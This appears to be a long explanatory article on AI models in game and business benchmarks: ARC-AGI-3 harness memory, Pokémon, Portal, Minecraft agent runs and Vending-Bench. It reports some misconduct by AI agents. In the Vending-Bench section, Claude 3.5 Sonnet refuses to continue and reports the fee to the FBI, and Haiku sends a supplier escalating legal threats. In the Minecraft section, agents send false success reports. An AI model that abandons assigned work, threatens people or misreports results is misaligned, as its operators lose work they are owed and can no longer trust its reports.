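The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games.

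A player who gets stuck can restart the current level, but the restart counts as an action (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, 2026). Players can therefore recover from most mistakes by using extra actions, whereas in Apple's Hanoi experiment a single wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

### The human baseline and the score

To find out how well people do, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen. Around ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It therefore calls the games 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person does not solve them all. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the public games, of which people finished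 145, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The harness stops a model that has used five times the median human number of actions. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first four and fails the last scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on those four levels, it scores 17%.

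The baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values. People who gave up are not counted, so the baseline on a hard level may come from a few good players. A score of 100% is therefore well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

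Only actions count toward the score, so a model can reason at length between moves without lowering it, while the human testers had to stop after 30 minutes at most.

### From less than 1% to 30%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

Some of these scores were probably low because of a misunderstanding about memory. The original prompt told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but did not suggest that they could use it to leave themselves notes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action. The foundation then changed the prompt to explicitly invite notes, but did not retest the six models it had already tested because of the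 cost.

Better notes would not have fixed everything, because a model that perfectly remembers a wrong theory will only apply it more consistently. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and found that the models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level depended on the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept to its theory and never recovered.

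By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI was puzzled that Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

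OpenAI reran the public games through its own API with two settings changed. One kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other compacted old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The foundation made the same comparison when it tested GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the two setups the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the hidden reasoning, which outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations. The table gives Astra's results on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation shows to AI companies' systems but does not publish. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies.

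| Reasoning effort | Score (%): Standard | Score (%): Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter, where all six scores are within about three points of one another, but with the Standard harness the scores range over 45 points. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. More reasoning per turn can partly make up for lost memory, but here it recovered far less than the adapter preserved.

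In the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was also about 3.66 times faster with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens. This comparison leaves out combinations it solved with only one harness.

### Why lost reasoning costs moves

Astra's notes help explain the gap. ARC Prize found them unusually precise and compact, written in a shorthand Astra made up as it played. In one game, the player clicks controls to rotate coloured mechanisms or change their length. Astra's note "9−=(39,4)" records which cell to click to shorten the colour-9 mechanism. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-stage plan.

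The plan gives the order of the stages but not the reason for it. Suppose Astra had worked out in its private reasoning that mechanism 10 can retract only after mechanism 8 moves out of the way, and had ruled out two other plans. It writes its plan in a note and makes the first click. The Standard harness keeps the note but drops the reasoning. On the next turn, Astra sees the new picture and the note, which are enough as long as everything goes as expected.

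Now suppose mechanism 10 gets stuck at length 3. If Astra still had its earlier reasoning, it could look for the assumption that had failed and try the next best plan. With only the note, it has to work out again how the mechanisms affect one another, and it may try a plan it had already ruled out. Redoing the reasoning takes time and tokens, but retesting ideas also uses up actions, which lowers the score. If the human baseline for the level is 30 actions and Astra would otherwise have matched it, ten wasted clicks lower its score from 100% to 56%, and 30 lower it to 25%.

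Deleting old messages adds to the problem. One picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 42 pictures. One of Astra's published notes comes from frame 708 of a game. If the harness still had that limit in September, the early pictures, in which Astra had found out what the controls did, had been deleted well before that frame. Astra would then have had to click again to find any control missing from its recent notes.

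This also explains why a model needs its history in some tasks but not in others. The last total is enough to continue the running-total task, but in ARC-AGI-3 the model's only information about the rules is what it has already worked out.

Compaction loses information too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. OpenAI has therefore given Codex, its programming agent, an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search the earlier record for anything the notes omit.

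### Why "none" beat "low"

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and only 17.5% with low effort. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so some of this difference could be run-to-run variance, but probably not all of it. The difference is 17.7 points, and its standard error is at most about 8 points if the 55 games are independent.

The foundation does not explain the result, but its earlier finding about models that replied with only an action suggests a reason. With reasoning switched off, a model can only work through a problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do a little of that work in hidden reasoning, which the harness deletes, and write only a short note in its reply. The adapter results fit this explanation, because with the hidden reasoning preserved, low effort did slightly better than none. Comparing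 the length of Astra's visible replies in the two Standard runs would be a simple test.

In the bottom row of the table, where reasoning was switched off, the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve in that case, so most of the gain presumably came from the way the adapter handles long histories. This is only an inference, because the foundation changed both memory settings together. Testing all four combinations of the two settings at each level of effort would separate their effects.

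### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. Instead, it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If that is right, failures in these games come mostly from misunderstanding or forgetting the rules, rather than from slips at a steady rate, which the constant-error formula assumes.

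People were still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

### Which harness measures the model?

The foundation originally wanted no special harness in its official results, partly because of an experiment at Duke University. Researchers there had built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 while working with a few public games. It raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such a harness mostly reflect the ingenuity of the people who built it. It also wants to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and it holds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes, which makes deciding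 what to write down part of the test.

OpenAI argues that the supposedly neutral harness distorts the result. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and Codex keep that reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests the model under conditions that are rare in actual use. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, accepted much of this in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but found this acceptable if the foundation reports the settings and the cost.

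The Duke result is a poor argument against the adapter, which contains no strategy for any game and brought Astra close to 100% on games that are not public. The human baseline also supports using the adapter, since the testers did not forget their thoughts after every click. But the foundation has a good point about comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement without the adapter. OpenAI's July comparison had a similar flaw. It compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's score on the semi-private ones, but even before any settings changed, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

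The foundation now publishes both results. Anyone using Astra through OpenAI's own products should expect a result closer to the adapter score. A developer whose harness drops the model's reasoning may get a much less consistent agent from the same model, and could easily blame the model.

A harness called PRO-LONG gave Astra a third kind of memory by letting it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on screen. Code that stores the state of the game doesn't lose it, but the foundation regards these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

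### Later models, and what the games leave out

Other companies caught up within weeks. The table shows scores from ARC Prize's *Results* alongside scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of static puzzles in which the model infers a rule from a few examples and applies it once.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8 | 100.0 |
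| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 61.3 | 2.8 |

The smaller models' scores show how little a test of single puzzles can reveal about longer tasks. DeepSeek's model solves more than three quarters of the static puzzles but scores under 6% on the games. The list does not give the harness for each score, so memory may explain part of the gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 reached 100% with a provider adapter.

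It is also unclear how unfamiliar these games still are to the newest models. Companies could train a model on many similar games without ever seeing the private ones. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their standard colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. If it has happened again, the models in the table are not entirely general-purpose when they play these games, and their scores are weaker evidence of how they would cope with something new.

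Even so, the foundation does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. It says the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite goal, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A model that has worked out a rule can therefore rely on it for the rest of the game. Nothing changes while the model is thinking. The games are also fairly short, and people who finished one took a median of 8.1 minutes.

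## Minecraft and Pokémon: runs of a day or more

People who finished an ARC-AGI-3 game typically took about eight minutes. A commercial video game can take a person dozens of hours, and a language model far longer. In a run of that length, a model will almost certainly lose something it needs or start relying on false information, so the result depends heavily on how well it recovers.

### Pokémon in 2025

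In Pokémon Red and the nearly identical Pokémon Blue, the player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and trains them to fight. To finish, the player has to win eight badges from "gym leaders" and then beat a final series of opponents. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that the model had won three badges, while the older Claude 3 Sonnet had never left the house where the game begins. The harness gave Claude screenshots and let it press buttons and keep notes.

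Anthropic also streamed Claude's play on Twitch, where it wandered for days in Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the game. Claude once decided to let all its creatures be knocked out, expecting to wake up in the town beyond the cave. But the game returns a defeated player to the last healing centre they used, so the plan could only undo Claude's progress.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, in a run that the independent engineer Joel Zhang set up. Zhang's harness gave Gemini much more help than Claude had, so the result doesn't show that Gemini played better. The harness read facts such as the player's position from the game's memory, kept a map of the explored areas, and let Gemini call on other copies of itself to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), the first run took 813 hours, and Zhang was still changing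 the harness during that time. A second run, with the harness left unchanged, took 406.5 hours.

Google's report also describes how Gemini got stuck. False information could get into the summaries and lists of goals that the harness carried forward, and Gemini would then pursue an impossible goal for a long time. It spent many hours looking for Tea, an item that players need in a later remake but that doesn't exist in the original game. Gemini had apparently remembered a fact about the wrong version, and the mistake persisted because it was in Gemini's notes. Once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini also tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans.

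When its creatures were low on health, Gemini also repeatedly brought up the need to heal them or escape, and it sometimes stopped using its route-finding tool for long stretches. Google describes this as simulated "panic" that accompanies visibly worse reasoning. The evidence comes from watching the run rather than measuring the effect, and the cause is uncertain. Creatures often run low on health in long, maze-like caves, where finding the way is also hardest. To separate the two effects, researchers could restart Gemini many times at the same spot, half the time with healthy creatures and half with injured ones, and compare how often it used the tool.

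Later models finished these games with much less wandering. On another developer's stream in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3. By the end of that year, Gemini 3 Pro had finished the longer sequel, Pokémon Crystal.

### Portal, with the game paused

In September 2026, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a puzzle game in which the player crosses rooms by opening pairs of linked doorways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Astra finished the game with 3,336 tool calls. The text it processed would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's usage prices, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it.

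The harness gave Astra screenshots and its character's position, and paused the game while Astra reasoned. Astra then submitted a sequence of inputs, which the harness carried out before pausing again. With the pauses removed, the video lasts about two hours, so the game was paused for more than 90% of the run. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* adds that Astra had no walkthrough or scripted help. Its training text very probably included walkthroughs, though, since Portal came out in 2007 and is one of the best-known puzzle games.

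Astra could therefore play from screenshots for a day. But mistakes in Portal are easy to recover from. Players can solve most rooms without keeping anything from earlier ones, and a player who dies restarts from a recent save. CozyBlaze says the run shouldn't count as a benchmark. In Minecraft, a player spends many hours gathering materials and can lose them all in a moment.

### GPT-6 Astra loses its stores

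A Minecraft player starts with no equipment in a large world made of blocks. The usual goal is to defeat the Ender Dragon, which lives in a separate region called the End. To open the portal there, the player needs up to twelve Eyes of Ender. Each eye requires one ender pearl, which monsters called Endermen drop, and one portion of blaze powder. One blaze rod makes two portions. The rods come from blazes, monsters that live in fortresses in the Nether, a region of lava and fire. Sleeping in a bed sets where the player returns after dying.

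Vals AI, which also ran the Poker Agent test, streamed GPT-6 Astra playing Minecraft in September 2026. Astra played from the screen with ordinary computer controls. PCGURU's *Ráeresztették a GPT-6 Astrát a Minecraftra* (2026) reproduces posts of 15 September in which Vals AI wrote that Astra had got further than any previous AI system. According to the posts, Astra built a semi-automatic farm for killing blazes and collected six blaze rods. It then found a warped forest, where Endermen are common, killed at least six of them and collected three ender pearls.

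Six rods make twelve portions of powder, enough for every eye in the portal, but the model had only three of the twelve pearls it might need. At about one pearl for every two Endermen, it would have had to kill around 18 more. It also still had to find the portal and fight the dragon.

Astra put these items in a chest beside its bed at its camp. A creeper, a monster that walks up to the player and explodes, then destroyed the chest and the bed. Vals AI wrote, "Later, on a coincidentally rainy day, Astra discovers it lost everything". Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra also died. That would explain why it discovered the loss only later, because a player without a bed returns to the world's original starting point, which may be far from the camp.

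The loss was smaller than the reset to zero that Tom's Hardware describes. A bed works as a return point only in the ordinary world, so the camp must have been there, and the explosion can't have damaged the blaze farm in the Nether. A new bed takes three blocks of wool and three of wood. If Astra still had the locations of the farm and the warped forest in its notes, it could have replaced the rods and pearls much faster than it first found them.

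*Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says Astra gave up exploring and fighting in Minecraft and farmed potatoes for several hours instead. It repeatedly told itself to carry important items and never to leave them in an unprotected chest. It also mistook sugar cane for a creeper, and later reminded itself that the tall green thing ahead was sugar cane.

Reports differ on the length of the test. Tom's Hardware and IT之家 give 141 hours, Zazoom's *GPT-6 Astra gioca a Minecraft per 121 ore ma perde tutto* (2026) gives 121, and PCGURU gives 21. IT之家 also says Astra had spent more than a hundred hours gathering what it lost, which, if correct, rules out PCGURU's figure. The run may still have been in progress when Vals AI posted about it, since Takenaka's *最新AI「GPT-6 Astra」が『マインクラフト』でクリーパーの襲撃に遭い“トラウマ化* (2026) describes the posts as a progress report.

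### Explanations for the potatoes

Viewers could see only that Astra changed activity and produced some text about creepers. Much of the coverage described it as sad, defeated or traumatised, but neither behaviour requires a feeling. The reminder about sugar cane would be useful to any player that had confused it with a creeper. PCGURU warns against treating the model as depressed and suggests that it reacted to an unexpected loss, misjudged its situation and followed patterns from earlier mistakes. According to IT之家, researchers have not settled whether the model was simulating emotion or simply pursuing its goal less well.

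Some farming made sense, because a player who has lost everything needs food before going back to the Nether, and potatoes are a safe supply. But about three Minecraft days pass in each hour of play, so several hours of farming take up a week or more in the game. The need to rebuild is therefore a weaker explanation for why Astra kept farming than for why it started.

Astra's new rule about storage may have made it too cautious. A player who carries everything loses everything on dying, so the rule makes each trip riskier while leaving less reason to stay near a chest. The safest way to follow the rule is to avoid danger altogether. Compaction could make this worse if the summary kept including the warning but little about why Astra had wanted rods and pearls.

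Farming may also have continued because the recent history was full of it, much as early errors led to more errors in the running-total task. If so, a few hours of farming potatoes would make another hour more likely, regardless of why it started.

Or Astra may have been imitating people. Its training text probably includes many stories of players who lost their belongings to a creeper and gave up. A model that predicts how such a story continues could write discouraged notes and then act on them, so simulated emotion could change its behaviour even if the model felt nothing.

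Models also settle into side tasks when nothing has gone wrong. AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a week in which o3 was supposed to play games. After a reminder on the first day, it played one session of the number puzzle 2048, announced that it would continue, and then went straight back to its spreadsheets. It spent five days searching for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. Language models running simulated businesses have gone off course too. The explosion may therefore not be the whole reason Astra failed to return to its plan, although the timing suggests that the loss mattered.

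Replays like those in the Diplomacy study could test these explanations. Researchers would rerun the few hours after Astra found the damage, 20 times under each of several conditions. In one condition, a neutral list of lost items would replace the discouraged notes. In another, the harness would restate the goal and the location of the blaze farm. To test whether earlier farming led Astra to keep farming, they could start from a later save and remove the recent farming from the history. If Astra went back to the Nether in 5 of 20 unchanged replays and 15 of 20 with the goal restated, a weakened memory of the goal would be a good explanation. Without such replays, IT之家's conclusion that Astra lacks an effective way of recovering from setbacks is based on one loss in one run.

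### Four Gemini agents and 605 deaths

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a team of AI agents had defeated Minecraft's Ender Dragon. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of Gemini 4 Argon into a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty. The prompt described the goal in one paragraph and didn't include a strategy or assign roles.

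Each agent controlled its character by writing short programs for Mineflayer, a public software library for Minecraft bots. It read the text the programs returned, such as its position, its inventory or an error message, and never saw the screen. Mineflayer can report blocks behind solid rock and plan a route around obstacles, but the agents had to decide what to do. They could talk through the game's chat. Each had a private memory and access to a shared one, and the harness used compaction. A fifth agent, which didn't play, checked the players' claims against the record.

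| Milestone | Time into the run |
|---|---|
| Portal to the Nether lit | 1 h 42 min |
| 15 ender pearls in a shared chest | about 5 h 30 min |
| Position of the End portal estimated | 10 h 46 min |
| End portal lit | 13 h 17 min |
| Dragon defeated | 27 h 14 min |

By the end, the team had died 605 times and written 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. By the p^n formula, the chance of every program running without an error would have been about 1 in 10^300, but a Minecraft player comes back to life after dying and can run a failed program again.

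The number of deaths also needs careful interpretation. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, and the world carried on while its agent read results and wrote the next program, which left the idle character an easy target. Other deaths were deliberate. When the dragon got stuck, all four players jumped into the void within six minutes of one another, because the game resets the dragon once nobody is left in the End.

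### One recovery, one stall and one false report

The team lost almost exactly as much blaze material as Astra did. The agent janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of powder, the amount that six rods make. A Ghast, a flying monster that shoots fireballs, also destroyed a pile of dropped items. But the pearls were in a chest, other agents were still working, and the team kept collecting powder until it had enough. Collecting the powder and getting it back to the ordinary world took more than six hours.

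The team nearly suffered a worse loss on the way to the End, when another agent, auratian, drowned while carrying all twelve finished eyes. Dropped items disappear after a few minutes. A third agent, bulicame, was only eight metres away. Both janesick and auratian sent it the exact spot and the minute at which the eyes would vanish, and it picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. The team needed both an agent close by and an accurate record of where the items were and how long they would last. If auratian had only reported that it had drowned, bulicame might have searched in the wrong place.

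The longest stall came in the End. Crystals on top of ten pillars restore the dragon's health, and players normally destroy them first. The agents kept attacking the dragon while the crystals were still intact. It killed them 69 times over the whole fight. Between attempts, they read the dragon's internal state from the game and wrote down rules, such as approaching only when it had landed. These rules may have made each attack safer, but the dragon kept returning to full health.

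About 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after the portal was lit, auratian pointed out that the crystals were healing the dragon. It also worked out how to destroy them without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt beside a pillar, climbing up and punching the crystal. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and forty minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

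Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini 4 Argon knows a lot about Minecraft from its training, and guides to the fight explain the role of the crystals. The agents probably had this knowledge but failed to use it, just as DeepSeek R1 could list a chess piece's legal moves but still chose illegal ones. The agents' readings of the dragon's health also showed that something was undoing the damage. Good notes did not help until one agent looked for the cause.

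A false report was a smaller failure, but it could have led the whole team to plan around something that didn't exist. One of auratian's programs announced in the chat that an action had succeeded when it hadn't, because the program sent the message without first checking the result. Two minutes later, auratian withdrew the claim, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch".

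In that case, auratian found its own mistake. One second after janesick burned to death carrying the powder, a message went out saying that janesick was on its way back with all twelve portions. Another agent, gyldenia, noticed the contradiction within three minutes. A lone agent can correct itself as auratian did, but it has no teammate to check its claims against what happened.

### Shared notes, saved code and teammates

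The agents had general instructions to check the result of every action, keep useful lessons in memory and build reusable tools, without specifying which lessons or tools. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items. The team turned the fix into a function, which appears in 655 of the 2,783 programs (24%).

Saved code has an advantage over a note because an agent has to find a note, understand it and remember to apply it, while a function applies the fix whenever a program calls it. By the end, the agents had 42 such functions that persisted between programs, including one for timed walking and a loop that kept a character afloat in water. More than half of all programs referred to a counter that made leftover code from an earlier program stop. Without the counter, an old program could have kept moving the character after a new one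 had started a different task.

Code also repeats mistakes reliably. The unguarded line that produced auratian's false report would have produced another every time the program reached that line after a failure. The instruction to test new tools on short tasks therefore mattered as much as the instruction to save them.

The four agents could work on different materials at once, so one death rarely stopped all progress. They could also rescue items or question a claim. Having four agents gave the team more chances to notice what the crystals were doing, but none of them acted on it for nearly eight hours. All four are copies of the same model and may share its blind spots.

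A larger group does not guarantee better results. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents that spent three hours trying to build a thriving civilisation in a survival world. They cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds, then crowded into shelters and rationed food using a ledger, written rules and permits. They sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 per agent per hour, compared with about two per agent per hour in DeepMind's run. Their vague goal may have contributed to the poor result, since it gave them no obvious next step. They also came to focus on food without having suffered a loss like Astra's, which is another reason to doubt that Astra's focus on potatoes must have come from despair.

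### Why the two runs are not a controlled experiment

It is tempting to conclude that Gemini recovers from losses and Astra doesn't, but the runs differed in almost everything else.

| | Vals AI's run | Google DeepMind's run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Players | 1 | 4 |
| What the model received | the screen | text from its programs |
| How it acted | ordinary computer controls | programs using Mineflayer |
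| Length | 141 hours (usual figure) | 27 h 14 min |
| Total playing time of all players | 141 hours | 109 hours |
| Most ender pearls reported | 3 | 15 |
| Result | stores lost, no dragon fight reported | dragon defeated |

The difference in time is small when the agents' hours are added together. Four agents playing for 27 hours used about 109 hours of play, compared with Astra's 141. Adding the hours also makes the often-quoted comparison with people less favorable to the agents. People report a median of 45 hours to finish Minecraft, which is well above the team's 27 but less than half of its combined playing time.

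Perception may matter more than the number of players. Astra had to recognise blocks and creatures from the picture, as people do, and mistook sugar cane for a creeper. An agent using Mineflayer would not have made that mistake, because Mineflayer identifies every nearby block and creature by name. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen remains much harder.

Two other projects also weaken the conclusion that a team is necessary. Faldor and colleagues cite a run of 15 September 2026 in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent defeated the dragon on Normal difficulty. The agent had only one character but much more human help, because its developers had given it 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The second project, which has Astra in its title, paired a planning model with another that chose the actions. It won in a world known for fast completions and on Peaceful difficulty,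 where there are no creepers to destroy an agent's stores.

Each of the two main runs also happened only once. DeepMind's was the researchers' first launch, so they did not pick the best of many attempts. But at the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and one failure with a rate from 0% to 97.5%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the results could not show which setup was more reliable even if the conditions had been equal.

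For a fair comparison, researchers would test one model with either screen or code and either one agent or four, running all four combinations on the same set of worlds, with several runs of each. DeepMind's run cost about $520 up to the win at Google's introductory prices, so ten repetitions would cost around $5,200. To study recovery, researchers could destroy the same stored supplies at the same stage of every run, then measure how long the players took to replace them and how often they gave up.

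## From games to agents at work

If we conclude that a model is a poor choice to run a business because it loses its queen to a simple fork in chess, we are assuming that games measure consistency, that work requires the same ability, and that mistakes are at least as hard to recover from at work as in a game.

Games are only a partial measure of consistency because a model can lose for other reasons. It may be weak at chess, or the harness may have deleted its reasoning, as it did in GPT-6 Astra's weaker ARC-AGI-3 runs. A cleaner test would use steps that any competent model can carry out, so that most failures come from failing to do so consistently. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built such a test in 2025.

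### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models manage a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email. A second agent, which stands in for a human worker, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and an economic model calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A run lasts 2,000 messages unless the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

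The harness gives the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. The agent can keep older information in a scratchpad and two kinds of searchable storage.

The researchers planned five runs for each model. One person also did the task once, for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest | Average units sold | Fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
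| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Sonnet earned far more than the human on average but sold nothing in its worst run. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one successful run and four that failed within a few days.

Most of the failures began with the same small mistake in state tracking. A supplier's email gave the expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the model assumed the goods had arrived, although they could still come later. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to stock. The models took this error message as a sign of a much larger problem, whereas a person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon.

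In its shortest run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank to one second, over goods that had in fact arrived. In o3-mini's worst run, the model started describing its actions in plain text instead of using the required format, and it did nothing effective for about 1,300 messages. The models rarely recovered. One exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave up early on but hundreds of messages later noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

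The final score can hide all this. When Sonnet contacted the FBI, it still had $476, more than GPT-4o had after an average run, in which it sold 258 items. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with vending machines at several sites, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

### Did the models run out of memory?

Sonnet's 30,000-token window was full after 51 simulated days on average, but its sales stopped only after 102. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of just 0.167 between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped. They conclude that growing input length can't be the only reason for the decline.

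The low correlation is almost entirely due to Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 and whose window filled on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average results are identical to its worst ones, which suggests that they come from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that a full window causes failure. A model that does more each day fills its window sooner and gets through fewer days in 2,000 messages, so the two dates would tend to move together anyway.

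A direct experiment provides better evidence. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. At least for this model, performance was worse with the larger windows, which hold more recent history.

Lost information may still have contributed. Once the context window is full, old messages drop out, and the agent can recover their contents only from its notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never retrieved one.

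### The vending test in 2026

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders. Their score is the money in the bank at the end.

The early kind of breakdown has largely disappeared among the best models. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, with a margin of ±$1,074. For the top ten models on the leaderboard, the margins range from 5% to 19% of each model's average. Even if these are standard errors, which would mean single runs vary about 2.2 times as much, the spread is smaller than in 2025, when Sonnet's worst run fell 79% below its average. Andon Labs reports that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the original test every model's activity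 dropped markedly after about 120 days.

Astra runs the business steadily but not especially well. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, about four times what Astra earns.

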